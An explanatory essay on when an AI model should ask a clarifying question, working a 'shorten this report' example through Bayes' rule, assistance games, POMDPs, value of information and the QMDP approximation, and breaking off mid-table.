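# Why conditioning on a conversation differs from planning to gather information about a user's goal

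## An ambiguous request as a decision under uncertainty

People who ask an AI system for help rarely spell out everything they want. An assistant that receives an incomplete request can act on its best reading or ask the user a question first. Decision theory explains when a question is worth asking, but it assumes a planner, meaning a system that compares its possible next messages partly by what it would know after sending each one. Today's AI assistants were developed from language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. A language model *conditions* on a conversation, meaning that everything in it so far affects the probabilities of the next words. Conditioning uses what the user has already said, while planning also considers how the user would answer a question.

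Suppose a user uploads a document and writes "shorten this report". Some people who write this want a one-paragraph summary, with probability 0.6, and others want the full text back with the same sections and fewer words, with probability 0.4. The right reply scores 1 and the wrong one 0. The assistant can also ask which version the user means, and the user will answer truthfully. Asking subtracts 0.1 from the score because it takes up the user's time and patience. Sending either version ends the conversation.

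| Assistant's next message | User wants a summary (0.6) | User wants a trimmed text (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Send a one-paragraph summary | 1 | 0 |
| Send the trimmed full text | 0 | 1 |
| Ask which one | −0.1, and the conversation goes on | −0.1, and the conversation goes on |

The numbers are hypothetical, but the situation is common. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, reports that people's requests often omit the program's expected behaviour or the constraints on how to build it. The study also gives a reason to penalise each question, because beyond a certain number, further questions often failed to improve performance or even reduced it, while the burden on the user kept growing. A model trained in the study to ask about what mattered matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

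The example simplifies by assuming that a reply ends the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can often correct an assistant afterwards ("no, I meant the whole thing, only tighter"). A wrong reply then also provides information, so there is less to gain from asking first. The example therefore somewhat overstates the value of asking, which matters most when users can easily correct a reply.

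### Goals, beliefs and Bayes' rule

The *goal* is what the user wants, which the assistant cannot observe directly. The assistant's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible goals, given the conversation so far. In the example, the belief assigns probability 0.6 to the summary and 0.4 to the trimmed text.

Bayes' rule states how a belief should change when the user sends a message. For each goal g, multiply the old probability b(g) by the probability that a user with that goal would send the message m, then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

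b′(g) = b(g) × P(m | g) ÷ Σ b(h) × P(m | h), where the sum runs over every possible goal h.

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 could arise as follows. Suppose that, of all the people who send an assistant a long report and want a shorter one back, 75% want a summary and 25% want a trimmed text. Most of those who want a summary write "summarise this", and only 20% write "shorten this report". Of those who want a trimmed text, 40% write "shorten this report". This gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for the summary and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 for the trimmed text. Dividing each by their sum, 0.25, gives 0.6 and 0.4. People who want a trimmed text are twice as likely to write "shorten this report", so that wording lowers the probability of a summary from 0.75 to 0.6. A summary is still more likely because three times as many people wanted one to begin with.

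A truthful answer to the assistant's question is an extreme case of the same rule. The answer "a summary" has probability 1 if the user wants a summary and 0 if the user wants the trimmed text. One of the two products is therefore zero, and the probability of the other goal rises to 1.

The probabilities P(m | g) are a model of how users talk, and the conclusion drawn from a message depends heavily on them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that how a belief changes depends on the person's whole policy (the rule by which they choose what to do or say for each goal they might have), because that policy determines how likely each observed action was. Suppose that everyone who wanted a summary wrote "summarise". Then "shorten this report" would rule out the summary and raise the probability of the trimmed text to 1, reversing the conclusion even though the message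 and the starting belief are the same.

The assistant should update only on what the user says and does. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that interprets ambiguous instructions in this Bayesian way, using a language model to score how likely an instruction would be under each hypothetical plan. They warn against also updating on the assistant's own actions. An assistant that has stood still might infer from its own inaction that the user's goal requires no help. In the example, the equivalent mistake would be to start drafting a summary and then treat the draft as evidence that the user wanted one. An outside observer, however, may draw on the actions of both parties.

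The arithmetic is easy with two goals, but real requests have an open-ended set of possible goals that nobody can list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore have a language model propose a handful of candidate goals in plain words and then rate how well each fits the conversation. They don't use the model's raw probabilities for the rating because, they note, those often shift with irrelevant features such as typos or text length.

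### The assistance game

Choosing what to do requires both a belief about the user's goal and a model of the whole exchange, including its actions and payoffs. The usual model is the *assistance game*, in which two players, the user and the assistant, share a reward that only the user knows at the start.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents an early version. At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant can see the state of the world and all the user's actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the user's total reward. The user follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action for each goal and situation. The policy need not be a good one, so the model can represent people who pursue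 their goals badly.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a full player in a game with a robot. The game begins with a random draw of the goal. Both players know the probabilities, but only the user sees the result. At each step both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the goal. This gives the user a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the rules require neither, because both gain when the robot understands the goal better. In one of the paper's examples, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what an unfamiliar button on the machine does.

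The two versions treat the user's choice of words differently. In Fern and colleagues' model, a person who wants a summary types "shorten this report" with some fixed probability, as in the update above. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the same person considers how the assistant will read the request, and might well type "shorten this to one paragraph" because the extra words prevent a mistake. If every user reliably did this, the assistant would have much less to ask about. The running example follows the simpler model, in which the user's phrasing habits are fixed.

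### What the assistant faces once the user's habits are fixed

Fixing the user's policy turns the two-player game into a problem with one decision-maker. Decision theorists call the resulting kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP: a sequential decision problem whose state is partly hidden. In the standard definition, given by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a POMDP consists of

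- a set of states and a set of actions,
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action,
- a reward for each action in each state, and
- a set of observations, with the probability of each one after each action.

The example has every item on that list. The state is the conversation so far together with the user's goal. The assistant can see the conversation, but the goal stays hidden and never changes. The actions are the three messages in the table, and the table's entries are the rewards. After a question, the next state is the same conversation with the question and the user's answer added. The answer is also the observation, and the user's fixed policy determines its probability. The assistant can therefore treat the user as part of the environment, which returns replies with known probabilities. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*,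 credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that, in assistance games generally, finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP.

A solution to the POMDP is best for the modelled user, but real users may phrase things differently or change their habits once they know the assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this limitation because exact solutions to the full game are intractable to compute in general and may assume that people reason more strategically than they do.

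In a POMDP, a correctly updated belief contains everything the assistant needs from the past, so rereading earlier messages would add no information about the hidden part of the state. Planning can therefore treat beliefs as states. In the example, an action moves the assistant from a belief of 0.6 to another belief, and the planner can compare actions by the beliefs they lead to as well as by their immediate rewards.

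Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP therefore makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. They illustrate this with a game that has two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The player can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the player starts at fifty-fifty and hears the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there rises to 0.85, and a second sound from the left raises it to about 0.97. When the game repeats indefinitely, the best policy from an even start is to listen until the player has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, and then to open the opposite door. Listening gets no special bonus for being informative, and is worthwhile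 only because it leads to better choices of door. Asking the user "which one?" is the same sort of action, except that the user's answer is always true and one question is enough. Its gain can be calculated from the same few numbers.

The computation soon becomes impractical as the number of goals and the length of the conversation grow. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant policy in their model is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems of this kind. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that existing POMDP solvers cannot handle goals and messages in ordinary language. The POMDP is best thought of as a standard for judging an assistant's choices, since few assistants could solve it.

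### What training rewards at each stage

Developers train a language model in stages, each with a different measure of success. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual sequence, which begins with *pretraining* on a huge and varied collection of text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the collection contains an exchange in which someone wrote "shorten this report" and received a summary. The model's score depends on the probability it gave to each token of the summary, given the text before it. The score does not depend on how useful the summary was to the person who received it.

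The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* on a curated set of instructions paired with good replies. The model is scored as before, but only on the words of the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of these methods from a statistician's perspective, describes this stage as imitating ideal responses written by people. A person whose writing a model learns to predict in this way is a *demonstrator*.

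Developers use *preference training* for qualities that are hard to specify through a single correct reply, such as politeness and tone. People compare several replies from the model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the language model shifts towards the replies that scored well, within limits that preserve its command of language. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Preference training is called *single-turn preference training* when each judgement concerns one reply.

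Generating, scoring and adjusting is called *reinforcement learning*. Developers use it to train models on preferences and on skills such as mathematical reasoning and the use of software tools. In most of these cases the reward follows a single reply or a single task. In *multi-turn reinforcement learning* the reward comes only after several exchanges with a user, so the payoffs in the table above could serve directly as the reward.

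Deployed assistants have been through most of these training stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that developers now combine the stages in increasingly elaborate pipelines. This makes it hard to trace a finished assistant's behaviour to any one of them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave language models both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The models often recognised ambiguity when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when simply asked to answer, they overwhelmingly answered directly and rarely asked what the user meant. Giving them retrieved background text made them even less likely to ask. The models seem to have had roughly the right belief and not acted on it, but the experiment can't show whether prediction, imitation or preference training caused this.

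Even without the later stages, a system that only predicts the next message could reach the belief of 0.6 and 0.4 as well as anyone. It could also write a good clarifying question, since the people whose text it learned from sometimes wrote them. But does it have any reason to ask one?

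## When a question is worth asking: the value of information

A question is worth asking if its answer might change the reply and the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. Decision theorists call that improvement the *value of information*: the expected score of the best reply after the answer, minus the expected score of the best reply now. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take the idea from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for a conversation. In slightly simpler notation, the value of asking a question q is

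VoI(q) = Σ P(o | q) × max E[U(y) | q, o] − max E[U(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers o, and each maximum runs over the possible replies y. U(y) is the score of a reply, and every probability also takes account of the conversation so far. Before the minus sign, the assistant picks a reply separately for each answer. After it, the assistant has to pick a single reply for everyone who might have sent the same message. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the name "value of information" for the part before the minus sign alone, so their figures aren't directly comparable.)

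In the example, sending a summary now has an expected score of 0.6 and sending the trimmed text has 0.4, so the assistant's best expected score without asking is 0.6. A truthful answer lets it send the right version every time, for a score of 1. The value of asking "which one?" is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Subtracting the 0.1 penalty for asking leaves an expected score of 0.9. Asking would still be better at any penalty below 0.4, so the assistant can decide correctly with only a rough idea of the user's patience.

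Costs and scores have to be in the same units, so someone has to choose how to convert between them. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) studies systems that question users before making a decision on their behalf. Each question has a fixed cost, which can represent the mental burden on the user or the time the question takes. In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tasks, the cost depends on the message's length. It is zero up to a word budget, then rises to 1 at twice the budget, which equals the difference in score between a useless reply and a perfect one.

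### The same question at different beliefs

The value of the question depends on the assistant's belief about what the user wants. Suppose the user has nearly always wanted one-paragraph summaries, so the probability that they want one now is 0.95. Sending a summary now has an expected score of 0.95, while asking first still yields 0.9. The question's value is 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 deducted for asking.

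| Probability that the user wants a summary | Best reply now | Value of asking | Ask first, at a cost of 0.1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Either |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Send the summary |

If the user has one of two possible goals and will answer truthfully, the value of asking equals the probability of the less likely goal. The assistant should ask whenever that probability is above 0.1. The user's request made the assistant less sure, lowering its belief in the more likely goal from 0.75 to 0.6, which raised the value of asking from 0.25 to 0.4.

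Real answers are less reliable. Asked whether they want the short version or the full one, a user might say "the short one" and mean the full text with fewer words. If answers are right 80% of the time, an assistant that follows them scores 0.8, and the value of asking falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so asking is still worthwhile. If answers are right only 60% of the time, the value is zero. Hearing "the trimmed text" would then lower the assistant's belief that the user wants a summary from 0.6 to 0.5, and sending the trimmed text would be no better than sending the summary it already had in mind.

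### Learning something that doesn't matter

The 60% answer does carry information, since it moves the belief. Questions are often chosen by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty, and under that criterion the change would count in the question's favor. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ b(g) × log₂ b(g), in bits. A fifty-fifty belief has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0.

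Information gain and value of information can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the report is for a colleague or a client. Each is equally likely, the same reply would suit both, and the reader's identity is unrelated to which version the user wants. Asking "who is it for?" resolves one bit of uncertainty. Asking "which version?" resolves 0.97 bits, because the assistant already considers one version slightly more likely, at 0.6 to 0.4. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the reader, lose 0.1 for asking, and still have a 60% chance of sending the right version. A planner wouldn't ask about the reader, because the answer couldn't change its reply.

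M R and colleagues give a more natural example. A user requests an image of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Either answer would settle something the request left open, but if the image is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more. The assistant has to consider what the image is for to recognize this, because it can't tell from the questions themselves or from how uncertain it is about each answer.

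Stakes have the same effect. At a belief of 0.95, asking which version the user wants resolves about 0.29 bits, regardless of what a wrong guess leads to. Now suppose the assistant will email its reply straight to a client, and sending the wrong version scores −5 instead of 0. Sending the summary at once has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, while asking still scores 0.9. Asking is now the better choice, though the belief and the information gain haven't changed. A rule such as "ask until you are 90% sure" therefore suits only one combination of stakes and penalty for asking.

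Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show how information gain relates to the value of information. The expected gain from asking equals the information gain if a reply's score is the logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true goal, all costs are zero, and replying yields no information. Information gain is therefore the value of information for an assistant whose only aim is to be certain. For most assistants certainty is just a means, which is why the version of their method based on information gain kept asking after the answers had mostly stopped helping.

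### Why free information can't hurt a planner

If asking a question uses no time or other resources, asking before deciding never lowers the expected value of the decision, and it raises that value if there is any chance that the answer will change the decision. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents this theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Savage had proved a form of the result in 1954, and Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

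A graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the probability that the user wants a summary, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the expected score. Sending the summary gives a straight line that rises from 0 to 1, and sending the trimmed text gives one that falls from 1 to 0. The lines cross in the middle, at a height of 0.5. An assistant that always picks the reply with the higher expected score follows the higher line at each point, so its expected score forms a V.

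The user's answer will move the current belief to one of two points. If the answer is truthful, these are the two ends of the V, where its height is 1. The expected score before the answer arrives is the height, at the current belief, of a straight line between the two points on the V. For truthful answers, the line is flat at 1. The V has a height of 0.6 at the current belief of 0.6, so asking raises the expected score by 0.4. If answers are right 80% of the time, the belief moves to about 0.86 or about 0.27, and the line has a height of 0.8 at 0.6, for a gain of 0.2. If answers are right 60% of the time, both resulting beliefs lie on the right-hand arm of the V, so the line runs along that arm and there is no gain.

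On average, an answer cannot lower the best expected score available to the assistant. The expected score of a fixed reply is linear in the belief, so the best expected score is the maximum of a set of linear functions. Such a maximum is *convex*, meaning that it only bends upwards, and a line between two points on its graph never passes below it. This is true of the V, and it holds for any number of replies and goals. The possible beliefs after the answer average out to the belief before it, so the result follows from Jensen's inequality. It also follows without the graph, because after any answer the assistant can still send whatever it would have sent without asking.

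The theorem has conditions, and an assistant can violate several of them.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes a decision maker who knows that it will update its belief correctly and then choose the best act. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the same point for assistants: if the reply doesn't depend on the updated belief, the expected score after the answer is the same as before it. An assistant that sends a summary whatever the user says gains nothing from asking, and a 0.1 penalty for the question lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.5. Asking can still help an assistant that makes mistakes. If it learns which version the user wants but sends the wrong one 20% of the time, asking yields 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for a perfectly executed guess.

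The beliefs average out as they should only if the assistant has the right probabilities for the user's answers. Suppose an assistant treats every answer as truthful, but users misunderstand the question half the time. It follows the answer and scores 0.5, which is worse than if it had never asked, even though the answer was free. The theorem guarantees that free information looks worthwhile by the assistant's own probabilities, but whether the user is better off depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

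Asking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. In a more ordinary example, a user who is asked a question gives up and closes the window, so the assistant can send neither version.

Finally, the proof relies on Savage's version of decision theory, in which states of the world have the same probability whatever the agent does. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's version, where the value of an act includes what the act is evidence of. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. She now offers you a free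 look into the opaque box, and warns that her predictions are just as reliable for people who get this offer. A follower of Jeffrey's theory would presumably refuse, because after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, so agreeing to look would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. This doesn't affect the example, where the user already has a goal and the assistant's choice is not evidence about it.

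### Planning over beliefs

The value-of-information formula compares one question with an immediate reply. In a longer conversation the assistant may ask several questions, or do something else that prompts the user to reveal more. The general rule is the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of an action now in terms of the value of acting well afterwards. Kaelbling and colleagues give it for beliefs:

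Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) × R(g, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)

V(b) = max Q(b, a), where the maximum runs over every action a.

Q(b, a) is the value of taking action a at belief b and then continuing in the best way. The sum over goals g is the expected immediate reward. The sum over observations o is the value of everything that follows: for each thing the user might say, the probability of hearing it times the value V(b′) of the belief b′ it would lead to. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and in the example it is 1. (The full state also includes the visible conversation, which the notation leaves out.)

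Asking the question has an immediate reward of −0.1. With probability 0.6 the user says "a summary", the belief that they want a summary becomes 1, and the best next action scores 1. With probability 0.4 the user says "the trimmed text", and the best next action again scores 1. So for asking, Q = −0.1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9. Sending the summary has an immediate reward of 0.6 and no later reward.

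The sum over observations is what makes a planner care about what it will hear. It contains V(b′), and V already includes a choice of the best action, so each possible answer gets its own best reply. Without that sum, the question would be a pure loss of 0.1. (An approximation called QMDP keeps a term for the future but calculates it as if the goal were about to become known whatever the assistant did.)

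Planning adds a line to the graph. Kaelbling and colleagues represent a plan as a *policy tree*, which specifies an action now and a further action for every observation that might follow. The plan "ask, then send the version the user names" scores 0.9 whichever goal the user has, so it is a flat line at 0.9 that cuts off the bottom of the V. Asking is the best plan where this line is on top, between 0.1 and 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal value over any fixed number of steps is likewise the upper edge of a set of straight lines or, with more goals, flat surfaces. Its low points tend to lie at the uncertain beliefs in the middle, where the agent can't choose actions well.

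A POMDP needs no separate class of information-gathering actions because the same equation covers questions and all other actions. Kaelbling and colleagues note that in general every action both changes the world and yields information. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives ahead may crash and learn that it's in a dead end. They say optimal behaviour involves something like a value-of-information calculation, but a more complex one, because the agent weighs information, reward and changes to the world together.

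Methods that look only one step ahead can also go wrong, because they score a question as if the assistant had to act immediately after the answer. They can therefore miss a question whose main use is to make a second one worth asking. Boutilier gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring, where a user likes two neighbouring outcomes and the system doesn't know which two. Liked outcomes are worth between 0.9 and 1 to the user, and the other four are worth at most 0.1. There are six gambles, each giving one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and one safe option worth between 0.7 and 0.8.

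If we take the middle of each range, the safe option is worth 0.75 and a blind gamble 0.35. Suppose the system asks whether the user likes one particular outcome. If the answer is yes, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725, just below the safe option. If the answer is no, four pairs remain, and the best gamble is worth 0.5. The system would take the safe option after either answer, so a one-step calculation gives the question a value of zero, and a system using that method never asks anything. Yet two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair, and the matching gamble is then worth 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question, so if the answers are reliable, asking first is worth about 0.90 on average, compared with 0.75 for taking the safe option immediately.

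Boutilier's planner looks several steps ahead, so it can account for a series of questions leading to a better decision here. But because it relied on rough estimates of V, it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and in this problem it sometimes asked several questions about one outcome when it already had enough information to decide. The one-step method takes less computation, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a one-step estimate while acknowledging that it is short-sighted. Looking only one step ahead does no harm in the running example, because a single truthful answer resolves all the uncertainty.

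### Letting the user correct a mistake

A planner can sometimes do better by answering immediately than by asking. So far a reply has ended the conversation, but suppose that a user who gets the wrong version can object, and the assistant then sends the other one. Reading the wrong reply and writing a correction lowers the score by 0.2. If the assistant sends the summary first, it scores 1 with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the user objects, and the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly better than the 0.9 from asking.

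The Bellman equation also accounts for what happens after the summary is sent. The user's reaction is an observation, and an acceptance or an objection reveals the goal just as an answer would. Asking carries a penalty of 0.1 every time, while a correction carries a penalty of 0.2 only when the guess is wrong. At a belief of 0.6, the guess is wrong with probability 0.4, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With these penalties, asking is never strictly better at any belief, because the likelier of two goals is wrong at most half the time. If the penalty for a correction were above 0.25, asking would again be better at a belief of 0.6.

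Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this comparison into their assistant. They approximate the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely goal, which in the example gives 0.4, the chance that the summary is wrong. This assumes that users who get the wrong thing will nearly always say so, and the advantage of replying first depends on that. If users correct only half of the wrong replies and accept the rest, sending the summary at once yields 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.76. It beats asking only if users correct more than about 94% of the mistakes. A rate that high is plausible when someone expected ten pages and received one paragraph, but much less plausible when the summary has the right length and leaves out the one finding the user cared about.

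## QMDP: averaging action values over possible goals

Exact planning over beliefs soon becomes impractical, so engineers use approximations. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) proposed one of the best known, *QMDP*. It scores each action as if the agent were about to learn the hidden state, then averages the scores over the agent's belief. QMDP is relevant to language models because a model that learns to predict the replies of people who knew the goal also ends up averaging over goals.

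The name QMDP combines Q, the usual letter for the value of an action, with MDP, short for *Markov decision process*. An MDP is a POMDP in which the agent always sees the state, which makes it far easier to solve. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that standard methods solve MDPs efficiently, whereas no algorithm can solve every POMDP that runs indefinitely with discounted rewards.

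### Solving each goal separately

QMDP chooses an action in three steps.

1. Suppose the assistant knew the goal g. For each action a, work out Q(g, a), the score from taking a now and then acting as well as possible with full knowledge of g.
2. Average those scores over the belief.
3. Take the action with the highest average.

In symbols:

Q(g, a) = R(g, a) + γ × V(g)

QMDP(b, a) = Σ b(g) × Q(g, a)

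V(g) is the best score available from the next message onwards to an assistant that knows the goal. It is 0 if a ends the conversation. (The general formula also averages over the ways the state might change, but the user's goal stays the same throughout.)

Suppose the user wants a summary and the assistant knows it. Sending the summary scores 1 and sending the trimmed text scores 0. Asking "which one?" is unnecessary but loses only 0.1, so asking and then sending the summary scores 0.9.

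| Assistant's next message | Q if the user wants a summary | Q if the user wants a trimmed text | Average at a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Send the trimmed text | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask which one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An assistant that follows QMDP therefore asks, and 0.9 is also the true value of asking. With these three messages and truthful answers, the assistant makes the right choice at every belief, because it asks whenever the less likely goal has a probability above 0.1, as a full planner does.

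### The missing observations

The agreement depends on the answer being truthful. Multiplying out the QMDP formula and setting it beside the Bellman equation for beliefs shows why:

Exact: Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) × R(g, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)

QMDP: QMDP(b, a) = Σ b(g) × R(g, a) + γ × Σ b(g) × V(g)

QMDP keeps the same immediate rewards, but in the future term it replaces the sum over observations o and the updated belief b′ with the average score of an assistant that knows the goal. An action's score therefore depends only on its immediate reward and the resulting state of the conversation, not on what the action would reveal.

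QMDP is too optimistic because its formula lets the assistant choose the best action for each goal separately after hearing o, while a real assistant has to choose one action for all the goals that are still possible. A single action chosen for a mixture of goals can't have a higher expected value than the average value of the best action for each goal. The updated beliefs average to the current belief, so the QMDP score is never below the true value. The two are equal if the user's response settles the goal, or if the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect what the assistant should do next.

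If the assistant asks and the user answers truthfully, the assistant moves to one of the two ends of the V-shaped graph, where the height is 1. QMDP uses that height for every message that keeps the conversation open, whatever the user replies.

Suppose the user's answers are right only 60% of the time. Asking once and then replying has an expected score of 0.5, while sending the summary immediately has an expected score of 0.6. QMDP still scores the question at 0.9. An assistant following QMDP would therefore ask. Its probability that the user wants the summary would then be about 0.69 or 0.5, depending on the answer. It would ask again, because it replies only when one goal's probability exceeds 0.9. If each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, reaching that threshold takes about 24 questions on average. The user would receive the right version about 92% of the time, but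 the penalties for asking would reduce the expected score to about −1.5.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä, 2025) describes good decisions under partial observability as a combination of backward-looking inference, which updates the belief from what the agent has observed, and forward-looking planning, which takes account of observations still to come. QMDP starts from a correctly updated belief and does some planning, since V(g) accounts for the rest of the conversation. But in that imagined future, the belief jumps to certainty after one step instead of developing as new observations arrive.

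### Does QMDP ever gather information?

Many descriptions of QMDP say that it never gathers information. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, write that actions that help to identify the state are "always suboptimal" by its scores. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, make the same claim about a version of the tiger game in which opening the safe door gives 100, opening the tiger's door gives 0, and listening costs 1 and always reveals the tiger's position. They argue that an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so an agent using QMDP won't either.

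The conclusion doesn't follow, because QMDP averages before it chooses. An action can be second best in every possible state and still have the highest average, as the question does in the table above. With Arora and colleagues' numbers, if opening a door ends the game, listening scores −1 + 100 = 99 wherever the tiger is. Each door scores 100 or 0, which averages 50, so QMDP chooses to listen.

The original tiger game is a better test because the player's hearing is unreliable. In Kaelbling and colleagues' repeated version, the tiger is placed at random again after each door is opened. With a discount factor of 0.95, a player who always knew where the tiger was would earn 10 per door, for a total of 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. Listening therefore scores −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189. The right door scores 10 + 190 = 200 and the wrong one −100 + 190 = 90, so at even odds opening a door scores 145 on average.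 QMDP listens until the probability of the safer door exceeds 0.9. To reach that probability, the player must hear the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, which the optimal policy also requires.

QMDP arrives at it despite badly overestimating the value of the game, which it puts at 189 from an even start. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) reports a true value of about 19.4 for the same discount factor. Most of the error cancels out when the player compares actions, because the same overestimated future value goes into every action's score.

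In a footnote, Hauskrecht credits Littman and colleagues with noticing that "in some instances" QMDP never investigates, and adds that this isn't true in general. Others seem to have turned the observation about particular problems into a general rule as they repeated it.

### Stalling

An agent that listens because listening postpones a risky decision will accept any other way of postponing it. Suppose the assistant has a fourth message, "Let me look into that for you", which reduces its reward by 0.05. The user replies "OK", which contains no information about which version they want.

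If the assistant knew the goal, it could stall, losing 0.05, and then give the right reply, for a score of 0.95 under either goal. The average is 0.95, higher than the 0.9 for asking, so an assistant that follows QMDP stalls. Its belief is still 0.6 after the user says "OK", so the scores don't change and it stalls again. After ten rounds it has lost 0.5 and the user still has no report. The true value of stalling once and then asking is 0.85.

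Krale and colleagues give an independent example called the Guessing POMDP. The system is in one of two states with equal probability. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and either guess ends the game. The agent can also wait, which has no direct penalty, reveals nothing, and switches the state with probability 0.2. Waiting leaves the belief at fifty-fifty, so the best policy is to guess immediately, for an expected score of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at γ, or 0.95 with their discount factor, because it assumes the agent will guess correctly afterwards. Since this is higher than the 0.5 for guessing, an agent following QMDP would wait forever and score 0.

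The original tiger game doesn't have this problem, because listening is the only way to put off opening a door. If the player could also wait in silence for a reward of −0.5, QMDP would value waiting at 189.5 and listening at 189, so the player would wait forever and receive a discounted total of −10.

QMDP also gives a useful question the same value as a useless one with the same penalty. "Which version?" and "Who is it for?" both score 0.9, even though the reader's identity has no bearing on the reply. If the question about the reader is slightly quicker to answer and has a penalty of 0.08, it scores 0.92, and the assistant asks it. An assistant that maximised information gain might also ask it first, but would move on once it knew the answer. The QMDP assistant's next choice depends on its belief about the version, which hasn't changed, so it asks about the reader again.

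### Skipping a question worth asking

QMDP fails in the opposite direction when mistakes look easy to repair. Its scores can be read as losses compared with an assistant that knows the goal from the start. Asking loses 0.1 under either goal. Sending a summary as the final reply loses 1 if the user wanted the trimmed text, so its expected loss is 0.4, and asking looks better. If the assistant could still fix a wrong reply on its next turn, sending one would lose only as much as the repair does.

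Suppose the user is about to go into a meeting, and the assistant can send two messages. The first can be a question, which the user will answer, or a draft, which the user will glance at without commenting. The second is final. A draft of the wrong kind lowers the score by 0.05.

| First message | Q if the user wants a summary | Q if the user wants a trimmed text | QMDP score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
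| Ask which one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Draft a summary | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Draft a trimmed text | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

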